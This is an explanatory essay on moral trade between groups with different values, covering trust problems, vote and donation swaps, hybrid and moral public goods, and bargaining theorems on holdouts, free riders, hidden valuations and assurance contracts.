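Victoria can't watch what Paul eats, so she has to trust that he is keeping the deal, which Ord calls factual trust. Unlike a shopper who gets fruit on the spot, Victoria and Paul exchange promises about conduct that goes on for years, mostly out of each other's sight. Ord suggests several remedies. The parties can check receipts and end the deal if one of them cheats, or each can deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks its word. People with strict views about lying and promises may also make better partners. Most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would think it right to break an unenforceable deal if their reputation would not suffer and the money could do more good elsewhere.

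Pelc models the problem with a Democrat and a Republican who each have $100 to give to their own party or, under a deal, to public parks. Suppose each values a dollar for their own party at 1, a dollar for the other party at −1, and a dollar for parks at 0.5. If both fund their parties, the donations cancel and each scores 0. If both fund parks, each scores 100. But if the Democrat cheats while the Republican keeps the deal, the Democrat scores 150 and the Republican −50.

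Pelc expects stronger partisans to find the deal less attractive, but in his formula they gain as much as moderates from a deal that both sides keep, because that gain depends only on how much they value parks. Stronger partisanship does raise the reward for cheating and the loss from being cheated, so strong partisans have more reason to distrust each other.

People seem willing in principle to make such deals. In 2024 Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and someone on the other side each had $100 for opposing political causes, and could both give it to a charity they liked instead. When the causes were the two main parties, 86.2 per cent said they would agree, compared with 73 per cent when the causes were for and against abortion rights. The most common worry on Pelc's list was that the other person wouldn't keep the deal (27 per cent in the party version and 23 per cent in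 the abortion version). The money was imaginary and the sum was small, so the survey is better evidence that people don't find the idea repellent than that they would go through with it.

A moral trade also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal, and Paul has to believe that she wouldn't have raised her donations anyway. A contract can penalise Paul for eating meat, but it can't establish what he would have eaten without it, and Paul may not know either. Ordinary trade rarely has this problem, since a greengrocer wouldn't give vegetables away without payment. Ord thinks the problem is smallest between people who trust each other's honest judgement, and that it grows with the length of the deal.

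In bargaining theory's terms, the parties are unsure of the threat point, which is what happens without a deal. If A never planned to launch satellites, the sky would stay dark anyway, and B's payment of 80 would buy nothing. Such payments can also create the behaviour they are meant to stop. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope of being paid to give it up. He doubts that this would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did more harm than good. But if they stopped, the trades that would have been worthwhile would be lost too.

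### Votes, donations and forests

According to Ord, the best-known moral trades are exchanges of votes. A senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for the one policy that the senator cares about most. In the 2000 American presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader, a minor-party candidate, agreed to vote for Al Gore in states where he was closely matched with George W. Bush. In return, Gore supporters in safe states voted for Nader. This gave Gore votes where they could change the result without reducing Nader's national share, which had to reach 5 per cent for his party to qualify for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such exchanges were legal.

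The website Repledge was meant to apply Rebecca and Christopher's approach to gun campaigns to party donations. It would have matched Democratic donations against Republican ones, sent the matched money to charity, and passed the surplus to whichever party had raised more. It never ran. Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions stopped it, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on them. But Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved the platform and that the money ran out.

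Some deals have been larger. In 1987 the environmental organisation Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivian debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Pelc also cites the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay for the protection of Brazilian rainforest. He says Brazilians may also value the forest for moral reasons but, being poorer, are more willing to give up some of it for economic development. Of all these cases, this is the closest to buying a shared outcome, because Norway pays for some influence over a forest that it doesn't own and can't have a private copy of.

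Norway can pay Brazil to protect its forest partly because Norway is rich. Pelc expects the two countries to value the forest more similarly as their wealth converges, so a richer Brazil might need a larger payment, or might protect more of the forest unprompted. Political polarisation also makes moral trade harder. Victoria and Paul could trade because each cared little about the other's cause. If people's views on diet, poverty, guns and climate all match their party's, it is harder to find an issue that one side cares little enough about to concede.

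### Different places, times and risks

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider what moral trade could achieve in a far richer future, in which people decide how to use whole galaxies. Some familiar reasons for trade would weaken. For example, investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, and good AI advice might bring their expectations closer together. But groups could still differ in which places they care about, how much they care about when they get things, and how much risk they will accept.

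In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of that essay, MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. In the example, each group owns half of the Earth and half of the distant galaxies. The numbers below are percentages of the most that each group could get by its own values.

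| | Value to environmentalists | Value to utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| All of the Earth | 90 | 1 |
| All of the distant galaxies | 10 | 99 |
| Half of each, without a trade | 50 | 50 |
| After the trade | 90 (the Earth) | 99 (the galaxies) |

Each group ends up with nearly everything it wanted, although neither has changed its values and nobody has produced anything new.

Groups can similarly trade when one is more patient than the other. Suppose an impatient group values a unit of resources in fifty years at a tenth of a unit today, while a patient group values the two equally. If the impatient group gives up five future units for one unit now, it gains 0.5 by its own values and the patient group gains 4 by its own. Groups can also trade when they differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group that doesn't mind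 risk values a claim to it at half a galaxy. A more cautious group might value the same claim at 0.3, and would be willing to sell it to the first group for 0.4.

These trades all work by dividing things up, which nobody can do with a shared outcome. But groups that value private goods differently can trade those goods for control over a shared outcome. The groups can't each take half of the Earth's climate, but the utilitarians might let the environmentalists decide climate policy in return for a claim to more galaxies. This helps most when only one side cares much about the shared outcome, and less when both would give up almost anything to control it.

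### Hybrid goods

Two groups can sometimes do better by using the same resources for both their aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They could build one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, instead of each building its own. Such a society would be a hybrid good, which is a use of resources that largely satisfies two or more moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy them all almost completely.

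A little arithmetic shows how much a hybrid good can add. Suppose n groups have equal shares and linear values, and none of them cares about the others' projects. Without a deal, each group gets 1/n of the most it could get if it controlled everything. Now suppose they put all their resources into a hybrid good that satisfies each view to a fraction h of that maximum. Each group then gets h, so its value has changed by a factor of

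h ÷ (1/n) = n × h.

The groups gain only if h is larger than 1/n. Because h can't be more than 1, the deal can multiply each group's value by at most n.

| Number of groups | Each view satisfied by the hybrid good | Each group without a deal | Effect of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 50% | Value falls to 0.8 times |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | Value rises 1.8 times |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | Value rises 5 times |
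| 100 | 90% | 1% | Value rises 90 times |

Two groups can therefore at most double what they had. A hundredfold gain needs at least a hundred groups and a good that is almost perfect for all of them, which is a lot to expect from a single use of resources. If each group already gets some value from the others' projects, it gives up more by trading, so the hybrid good has to be even better.

Groups rarely have equal shares, and compatibility between their views can matter far more to a small group than a slightly larger share would. Suppose one group has 90 per cent of the resources and another has 10, and the best hybrid good satisfies each view to 60 per cent. The larger group won't agree to put everything into the hybrid good, because it would fall from 90 to 60. But the two groups could put a fifth of all resources into it and leave the rest to the larger group, which would raise the larger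 group to 92 and the smaller to 12. If the hybrid good satisfied each view to 99 per cent, they could put everything into it, and the smaller group would rise from 10 to 99.

A joint project may also suit one side better than the other. Ord describes two people who would each spend a Sunday afternoon on their own project but could achieve more by working on the same one. Say working alone is worth 10 to each, while working together is worth 16 to the person whose project they choose and 8 to the other, so neither wants to join the other's project. If they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect 12. Or the person whose project they choose could move some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

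Groups with similar views can have less to offer each other than groups with little in common, because they may want to use the same thing in different ways. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. No single act of worship serves both gods, so Annie and Bob compete for the same time and buildings. Suppose a shared temple would satisfy each of them to only 30 per cent. They would do better to divide their resources and get 50 per cent each. Annie and Claudia might reach 80 per cent each with a protected forest that is also a place of worship.

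How much this matters depends on how common linear values become. A rich world could satisfy many wants almost completely with a small fraction of its resources. Once those wants are met, though, very rich people may spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they always want more of. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade are unlikely between groups whose values are linear and give the distant future full weight, because the best use of resources on one such view is probably too specific to serve another as well.

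### Goods that everyone values a little

Christiano coined the term "moral public good" for something many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it, such as the end of extreme poverty. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) contains a model in which such goods produce very large gains even for people with linear values.

In the essay's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can use it to run simulations of themselves ("self-sims"), which nobody else values, or to make "consensium", the essay's name for something that everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own self-sims at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. If only one person switches to consensium, they give up 1 for 0.001, so without a deal everyone makes self-sims and gets 1. If everyone switches, each person gets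 value from all million galaxies, which comes to 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Each is then a thousand times better off by their own values, even though they still value a galaxy of their own self-sims more than a galaxy of consensium.

Consensium fits the formula for hybrid goods, with n = 1,000,000 and h = 1/1,000, so it satisfies a great many people very poorly. According to the essay, this makes large gains easier to find, since people need only one modest thing in common instead of a good that is nearly perfect for every view. In the example, any group of more than 1,000 people would gain by switching to consensium together.

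In a more detailed version, people also want basic goods such as food and shelter, and the more they have of these, the less they gain from another dollar's worth. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is the person's spending on basics, y is their spending on their own self-sims, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. There are 10 billion people, the world's wealth is $100 trillion, and each good costs $1 per unit.

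| Who controls the resources | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In the third case, people coordinate, so each dollar that one person puts into consensium comes with a dollar from everyone else, $10 billion in all. This is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person, twice the 0.025 that a dollar of self-sims is worth, so nobody buys self-sims. After someone has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.05 when x is 100, so each person spends $100 on basics. Across ten billion people, that comes to $1 trillion, and the other $99 trillion goes to consensium.

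Each person has $10,000. Without coordination, they spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims, for a utility of 20 + 240 = 260. With coordination, they spend $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium, for a utility of 10 + 495 = 505. Utility slightly less than doubles, compared with a thousandfold gain in the first example, because each person values self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium and there are only 10 billion people. With 4 billion people, a coordinated dollar of consensium would be worth 0.02, less than the 0.025 from a dollar of self-sims, so nobody would fund consensium. Forethought considers it quite plausible that the ratio between the two values is a few thousand or a few million, and somewhat plausible that it is a few billion.

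On this model, spreading resources widely helps only if people can coordinate. Everyone would like the others to fund the shared goods while they keep making self-sims. Because of this free-rider problem, Forethought favours governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

Spreading wealth across more people can reduce spending on consensium if each person soon has enough private goods. Suppose one person has 1,000 units of resources, wants only 1 for private use, and would put the other 999 into consensium. If 100 people with the same wants share the 1,000 units, and each still cares more about the private unit than about a coordinated contribution, they keep 100 units in total and put 900 into consensium. In the other cases with diminishing returns that Forethought checked, coordination increased spending on shared goods or left it unchanged.

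Coordination doesn't increase spending on shared goods if people spend a fixed fraction of their budgets on them whatever the price. Someone who gives 5 per cent to charity may still give 5 per cent after learning that each dollar now does a billion times as much good. Forethought thinks people behave roughly this way today, which is a serious reason to doubt that the large shift in the table would happen.

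The model also applies only when people share some values but not all of them, because they have no need to trade if they agree about everything and no consensium to fund if they agree about nothing. People may also prefer to coordinate in smaller groups. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values national benefits 100 times as much as consensium, so coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to them as coordinating with 10 billion people worldwide.

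Nobody in the model dislikes consensium or objects to anyone's self-sims. A and B's situation is different because one group's satellites spoil the other's sky. The model therefore applies best to shared outcomes that everyone wants but nobody will provide alone, such as protection against human extinction, and less well to outcomes that groups want to push in opposite directions.

### Good for the parties, and for everyone else

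Moral trade helps people get what they already want, so its value depends on what they want. A trade makes things better by the values of the people who make it, but Ord points out that it can make things worse by everyone else's values, and by the correct moral view if there is one. He thinks this is unlikely on the whole, because most people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. Forethought is less sure. People might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which Forethought regards as worth nothing. In either case, it might have been better if they had spent the money on themselves.

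Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore distinguish between how much each group gains by its own view and how good the world is after the trade. If nobody with resources holds a moral view, nobody will bargain for it. MacAskill thinks the most likely way to get a future close to the best possible is for some people to reach the right moral view and then trade with the rest. But his best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth only about 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. His reasons include linear values, threats between groups and the concentration of power.

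Some beings hold no resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and organised. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. People who don't yet exist can't do it either. Digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences, might never complain if their makers designed them to enjoy serving.

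In a bargain between groups with secure shares, digital minds that have no shares count only as far as somebody with resources cares about them. If most people care little about digital minds but could treat them better at low cost, a minority that cares a lot could pay for the change. If better treatment would cost the majority 5 and the minority would pay up to 20, the deal goes through. If it would cost the majority 25, the deal fails however badly the digital minds suffer, unless the minority's offer rises with their suffering. That outcome is still efficient in the sense used so far, because the digital minds are not parties to the bargain. They would be if they had shares of their own, but somebody has to decide that before the bargaining starts, and the groups that already hold shares may have little reason to give any up.

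## Holdouts, free riders and hidden valuations

In most of the deals described so far, each party knows what the others want. In practice, B might have little more than A's word for what the satellites are worth, and A would benefit from exaggerating. When more groups are involved, each can also hope that the others will bear the cost.

### The right to refuse

Suppose ten companies are allowed to launch satellites. Each company's satellites are worth 6 to it, and any one company's would spoil the dark sky, which B values at 100. To keep the sky dark, B has to pay all ten not to launch. If nine accept 6 each on condition that the tenth also agrees, the tenth can ask for up to 46 before B would rather give up. If B has already paid the nine, the tenth can ask for nearly 100. Every company would therefore like to sign last. A company that waits for this reason is a holdout, which is a party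 that withholds necessary consent to get a larger payment.

Now suppose one company owns all the satellites and asks for 65 not to launch them, and ten groups of stargazers each value a dark sky at 10. Any seven groups can cover the price, and the other three are then free riders, who enjoy the same sky without paying. The deal doesn't need their consent, so they can't block it. But if more than three groups try to free ride, the company launches.

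Holding out and free riding both depend on the right to refuse, which is part of having a secure share. If a group had to sell whatever others valued more, or pay for whatever others thought it would enjoy, it would not fully control its own resources. Secure shares therefore protect each group's ability to hold out and free ride, as well as protecting it from theft.

Holdouts are common where decisions need everyone's consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives the example of the World Trade Organization, which missed a December 2002 deadline because one member blocked consensus. When Finland and Sweden were considering NATO membership in 2022, observers read a public announcement by Turkey's president as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other members.

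In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, several players divide a fixed sum and nobody hides anything. At the start of each round, each player can declare that it will reject any offer below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a certain probability. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If everyone must agree, the model always has an equilibrium with wasteful delay. It has an efficient one only if there are few enough players and declarations are likely enough to bind. If all but one must agree, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can leave out a player who demands too much.

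This small change in the rule brings a large improvement, at least when the players are dividing money. But if one of the ten companies is left out, it launches and spoils the sky, unless the others have the power to overrule it.

### Two parties who don't know each other's valuations

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest version of the problem, in which one seller owns one object that one buyer may want. In the night-sky case, A owns the right to launch and B wants to buy it. Each party knows its own valuation but knows only how likely the other's possible valuations are. The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Ideally, a negotiation would meet four conditions:

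1. Each party does best by acting on its true valuation instead of bluffing.
2. Neither party, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose by taking part.
3. No outsider has to put in money.
4. The trade happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all four conditions. The proof covers haggling, auctions and mediation. For any negotiation, one can imagine a mediator who asks each party for its valuation in confidence and then makes the moves that party would have made. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by making different moves in the original negotiation. So it is enough to show that no scheme based on honest reports can meet all four conditions.

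Suppose A's and B's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a mediator wants to carry out every worthwhile trade. B is tempted to understate its valuation to get a lower price. The mediator can remove this temptation by charging B a price that doesn't depend on B's report. That price is A's valuation, the lowest report at which B would still get the deal. By the same reasoning, the mediator must pay A whatever B's valuation is. If A's is 60 and B's is 100, B pays 60 and A receives 100, so the mediator is short by 40, which is the whole surplus. Other payment schemes can change how large the shortfall is in particular cases, but they can't reduce its average. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula, an outsider would have to contribute on average at least a sixth of the range, or about 17, which is also the average gain from trade.

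Without an outsider, the best the parties can do is trade only when B's valuation exceeds A's by at least a quarter of the range, here 25. A simple game studied by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if B's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, A asks for two thirds of its valuation plus 25, and B offers two thirds of its valuation plus about 8. With valuations of 60 and 100, A asks for 65, B offers 75, and B pays A 70 to keep the sky dark. If the stars are worth only 80 to B, it offers about 62, which is less than A's 65, and the deal fails even though both sides would have gained from a price of 70.

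Under this rule, trade happens for 28 per cent of all pairs of valuations, while it would be worthwhile for 50 per cent. But the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. With the range scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade went through, so the parties get

(9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32

of the possible gain, or about 84 per cent. For two groups with a lot to gain from a deal, this is a fairly mild limit.

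The problem may also be milder than the theorem suggests. The proof assumes that every valuation in each range is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. The proof also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to a party however rich it is. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop that assumption and find cases in which efficient trade is possible. In a later version, they conclude that it is possible if wealth or aversion to risk affects the parties' choices strongly enough. Shared outcomes that matter a great deal may well meet this condition, since paying for one can take much of a group's wealth.

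The theorem depends on the right to refuse. As Myerson and Satterthwaite note, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient, self-financing schemes in which parties report their valuations honestly. But a party that already knows its own valuation may expect to lose under such a scheme, and would then refuse to take part if it could.

### A project that costs 0.4 a head

The losses can be far larger with many parties. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a proposal that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what it is worth to them. They proved that if these valuations are independent, then under very mild conditions the chance that a worthwhile proposal is accepted falls towards zero as the group grows.

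Suppose that each person values a dark sky at somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that keeping it dark costs 0.4 for each person in the group. In a large group the average value will be very close to 0.5, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile, by about 0.1 a head. It still almost never goes ahead, for the following reasons:

1. In a large group, one person's report hardly ever changes the decision.
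2. If people who report 0.9 pay more than people who report 0.1, someone with a value of 0.9 does better to report 0.1. The sky is about as likely to stay dark, and they pay less. To keep reports honest, the scheme has to charge everyone nearly the same.
3. Someone who values the sky at close to 0 will refuse to pay much more than 0.
4. Everyone therefore pays almost nothing, and the group can't raise 0.4 a head.

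Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, gives a budget condition that makes this exact. A person with value v adds less than v to the budget, because people with higher values could pretend to have value v, and the scheme has to leave them enough to make honesty worthwhile. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this takes away 1 − v, which leaves

v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1.

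A person with a value of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the budget, a person with 0.5 adds nothing, and a person with 0.1 reduces it by 0.8. For the scheme to pay for itself, these amounts must average at least 0.4 across the occasions when the project goes ahead. The average value on those occasions must then be at least 0.7, but a large group's average value is almost always close to 0.5. The table gives the best result that any voluntary, self-financing scheme can achieve under this condition.

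| Number of people | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Highest possible chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | about 40% |
| 10 | 86% | about 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one in a billion |

Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everybody knows that a yes is efficient, yet its probability still goes to zero, so the failure does not depend on doubt about whether the project is worthwhile. It would help to know that every person values the project at more than an equal share of the cost. If all values lay between 0.5 and 1, everyone could pay an equal share of 0.4 and nobody would have reason to object.

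The result also depends on the cost rising with the number of people. Norman reports that if the total cost stays fixed, a large enough group can come close to efficiency, because a tiny payment from each person is enough. A telescope that watches for asteroids, for example, costs the same however many people it protects. But if a shared outcome requires compensating everyone who loses by it, the total cost grows with the population.

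A group can sometimes keep out anyone who doesn't pay, for example by putting a gate on a park. Norman shows that in a large group, charging everyone the same entrance fee is then close to the best scheme. The fee works only if the cost is low enough. If people's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fee raises the most when it is set at 0.5. Half the people then pay it, which raises 0.25 a head, enough to cover a cost of 0.2 a head but not 0.4. A group can't charge a fee for a dark sky, because it can't stop people who don't pay from seeing it.

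People's valuations are rarely independent, and neighbours often want similar things. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allow for this and reach much the same result. People who would gain from a change understate their gains, and people who would lose exaggerate their losses. In a large group, either nothing changes or the process forces something on people who would have refused it. The proof covers anonymous procedures. In theory, a designer who knew how each person's beliefs about others related to their own preferences could get people to reveal their true valuations, but Lehrer and Neeman doubt that anyone could collect such information in a large group.

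Lehrer and Neeman cite American oil fields as their most striking example. Many landowners may sit above one pool of oil, and running the field as a single unit, called unitisation, usually gets more value from it than letting each owner drill. Americans first found petroleum in 1859, but as late as 1975 as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were not completely unitised, despite general agreement that unitisation was efficient. These figures, which Lehrer and Neeman take from the economists Libecap and Wiggins, don't separate hidden valuations from other causes of delay. But Lehrer and Neeman report that in Libecap's case studies of property reforms, the number of people involved and uncertainty about their costs and benefits affected how quickly reform came.

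### Staying out of the negotiation

Mailath and Postlewaite's requirement that everyone agree removes one obstacle to bargaining, since nobody can stay away and still enjoy the result. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary negotiation has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain as Coase imagined.

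In the stargazing example, everyone knows that a dark sky is worth 10 to each of the ten groups and that the company wants 65. If exactly seven groups turn up and split the price, each pays about 9.30 and gains about 0.70. None of the seven wants to leave, because the deal would collapse, and the other three don't want to join, because they get the dark sky without paying. This outcome is efficient, but nothing determines which seven groups pay. Suppose instead that the groups can't coordinate and are all equally likely to turn up. That probability must be about 16 per cent for no group to gain by changing its plans, and at that rate seven or more turn up about once in 4,000 attempts.

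Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their model, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one. In the stargazers' case, a cost of 1 for sending a negotiator would be enough. Each of the seven would gain 0.70 from the deal but lose 1 by attending, so all would stay home and forgo a surplus of 35.

*Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) explains why it may not help for the groups to settle in advance who bears the cost of attending. That negotiation has up-front costs of its own, so the same difficulty returns. Gates and fees don't always stop people from staying out either. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which people stay away while others pay to build something, and later negotiate for access to it.

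The groups could also announce that they will buy the dark sky only if all ten take part. A group that believed this would expect to go without the dark sky if it stayed out. But if nine took part, they would gain 25 by buying anyway, so the tenth has little reason to believe the announcement.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract makes that announcement enforceable. People sign a promise to contribute, which takes effect only if enough others sign. Forethought was initially optimistic about using such voluntary contracts to fund moral public goods, but became doubtful for reasons it explains in an appendix to its essay.

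If the contract requires everyone's signature, each person who wants the good has a strong reason to sign. But the contract fails if even one person refuses, whether out of stubbornness or because the designer misjudged what that person wants. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, the chance that everyone signs is only about 37 per cent.

A contract that needs only 90 per cent of signatures can take effect even if a few people refuse, but this gives each person a reason not to sign. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value spending on consensium at 1 per cent of spending on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1. One person's signature changes the result only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case that person gets $9 of value for $1. If 900 or more others sign, the person has paid $1 for a contract that would have taken effect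 anyway. Signing and not signing are equally good for each person when everyone signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract then succeeds about a third of the time.

The contract is nearly certain to succeed only when the gains are enormous. If 100 million people value spending on consensium 0.1 per cent as much as spending on themselves, it goes through 99 per cent of the time. If they value it only 0.001 per cent as much, it goes through 0.001 per cent of the time, even though each signatory would still get $900 of value for $1.

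Forethought finds that, for a given valuation of consensium, the contract is more likely to succeed in larger populations. This looks like the opposite of Mailath and Postlewaite's result. The results differ because each person's benefit from consensium rises with the number of contributors while the payment stays at $1. In the night-sky case, each person's benefit and their cost of 0.4 stay the same as the group grows.

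Forethought also considered two variations. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a little if the contract fails, which makes signing slightly more attractive, but people may still hold out in the hope that others will fund the good. Quadratic funding matches people's donations with money from another source, and it is unclear who would supply that money without taxes. Forethought also cites a proof by the economists Saijo and Yamato that, for some classes of one-round schemes, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good open to all.

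In the model, everyone decides once, at the same time. A contract with several rounds, in which people could see signatures come in, might work better. Forethought says it has spent less time on such designs.

The paper considers another problem more fundamental. Suppose that people's preferences are easy to read and that a perfectly rational population would sign any deal in its interest, so a contract requiring every signature would work. A person who expects such a contract could change their own values beforehand to stop caring about the good. The designer would see that this person would refuse to sign, and would leave them out of the deal. The person does very well by their original values, because the others fund the good and they keep their money. But everyone who cares about the good has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody is left to pay.

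The designer could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about the good. Changing one's values would then be self-defeating, because anyone who did so would refuse to sign and the deal would fail. But this requires a way to check the history of people's values, and it starts a race between designers and contributors to commit first. Forethought doesn't claim to have shown that no solution exists. The scenario also assumes that people would be willing to give up a moral view to save money, which someone who holds the view sincerely might find repugnant. AI systems whose owners can retrain them may be less reluctant.

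### A bargaining club and a fee on prices

When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, one of them might hold out for an absurd price. One remedy Krier proposes is for the homeowners to form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so nobody can gain by signing last.

Krier argues that members would also report honestly, because an inflated figure might kill the deal and wouldn't raise the member's own payment, since everyone receives a common price. Whether this is true depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose ten homeowners would accept 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the site is worth 80 to the developer. The project is worthwhile, since the figures add up to 55. But if everyone must agree and receive the same payment, each must receive 10, so the total is 100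 and the deal fails. The owner who wants 10 also sets the price for everyone, and would gain by claiming 11 if the developer could afford to pay everyone 11.

Software could instead fix the price at 8 each before anybody reports. Nobody could then raise the price by exaggerating, but the owners who want 9 and 10 would refuse. If the club overruled them, the project would go ahead and leave them worse off. Paying all ten owners exactly what they enter would bring the total down to 55, but it would reward exaggeration. The club is useful because it stops owners competing to be last, but it can't resolve the conflict between honesty, efficiency and the right to refuse.

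Krier's further safeguard is a periodic fee, set as a percentage of the price each homeowner declares. At 2 per cent a year, an owner who would accept $500,000 but declares $10 million to block a development pays $200,000 a year instead of $10,000, which discourages bluffing. But an owner who truly wouldn't leave for less than $10 million also pays $200,000 a year to keep their home, and if they can't afford it, they must declare a lower price and risk having to sell. Groups with strong feelings and small shares could lose their shares in the same way.

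He also suggests that any coalition that vetoes a project should reimburse the wider public for what it loses, such as lower rents and shorter commutes. This would take account of people who now have no say in local vetoes. It would also change who holds the initial right, because residents who could once refuse for free would have to pay to keep the status quo. The public's losses are also hidden valuations, and people have a strong incentive to exaggerate them if someone else will pay.

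### Proving what a group wants

Hidden valuations would matter less if groups could prove their valuations to each other. Once valuations are known, the project that costs 0.4 a head is easy to fund, as long as everyone must agree to it and nobody can benefit without taking part. Each person could pay 80 per cent of what the project is worth to them, which averages 0.4 a head and leaves everybody better off.

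Groups might even volunteer proof of their valuations. If the stars are worth only 65 to B, B would want to prove it to get a lower price. A would then suspect that any buyer that offers no proof values the stars more highly, so a buyer at 75 would also want to prove its figure, and so on up the range. Eventually, A would take a lack of proof as a sign that the buyer has the highest valuation in the range.

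It is harder to say what would count as proof. Krier proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, to protect privacy. Such a proof could show that B's agent has recorded B's valuation as 65, but not that the record is accurate, and B has an incentive to use an agent whose records favour B. A convincing proof would have to draw on something that B couldn't easily arrange in advance, such as years of choices that involved sacrifice.

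Proving each group's valuation would remove the obstacles that Myerson and Satterthwaite and Mailath and Postlewaite identified, but a group whose valuation everybody knows can still decline to pay. In the stargazers' case, everyone knew that each group valued the sky at 10, and most groups still had reason to stay at home. Holdouts also arise in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, where nobody hides anything.

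### Making people pay

Taxation and majority rule work by removing the option to opt out. If a large group votes on whether everyone should pay 0.4 for a dark sky, the roughly 60 per cent who value it at more than 0.4 vote yes, and the proposal passes. Norman notes that simple voting schemes can come close to efficiency in large groups when everyone pays an equal share, because nobody can opt out. Dixit and Olson also end by outlining a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Forethought favours taxation because of its doubts about voluntary contracts.

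The other 40 per cent of the group pay 0.4 for something that is worth 0.2 to them on average. Voting can also reach the wrong answer because it ignores how much people care. Suppose that 60 per cent of people value the sky at 0.3 and the rest value it at 1. The average is 0.58, well above the cost, but the majority votes no. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* points out another weakness in the case for majority rule over unanimity, which is that it assumes the proposal is fixed in advance. A proposer who needs fewer votes may offer less.

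These drawbacks are more serious when groups have different values. In the 0.4 case, everyone likes the stars at least a little. But if A's supporters have 51 per cent of the votes, they could fill the sky with satellites and tax B to pay for the launch. Forethought makes the milder point that a minority's taxes may fund goods it is indifferent to while the goods it wants go unfunded. An outvoted group still owns whatever the majority leaves it, but its share is no longer secure in the sense the reply depends on.

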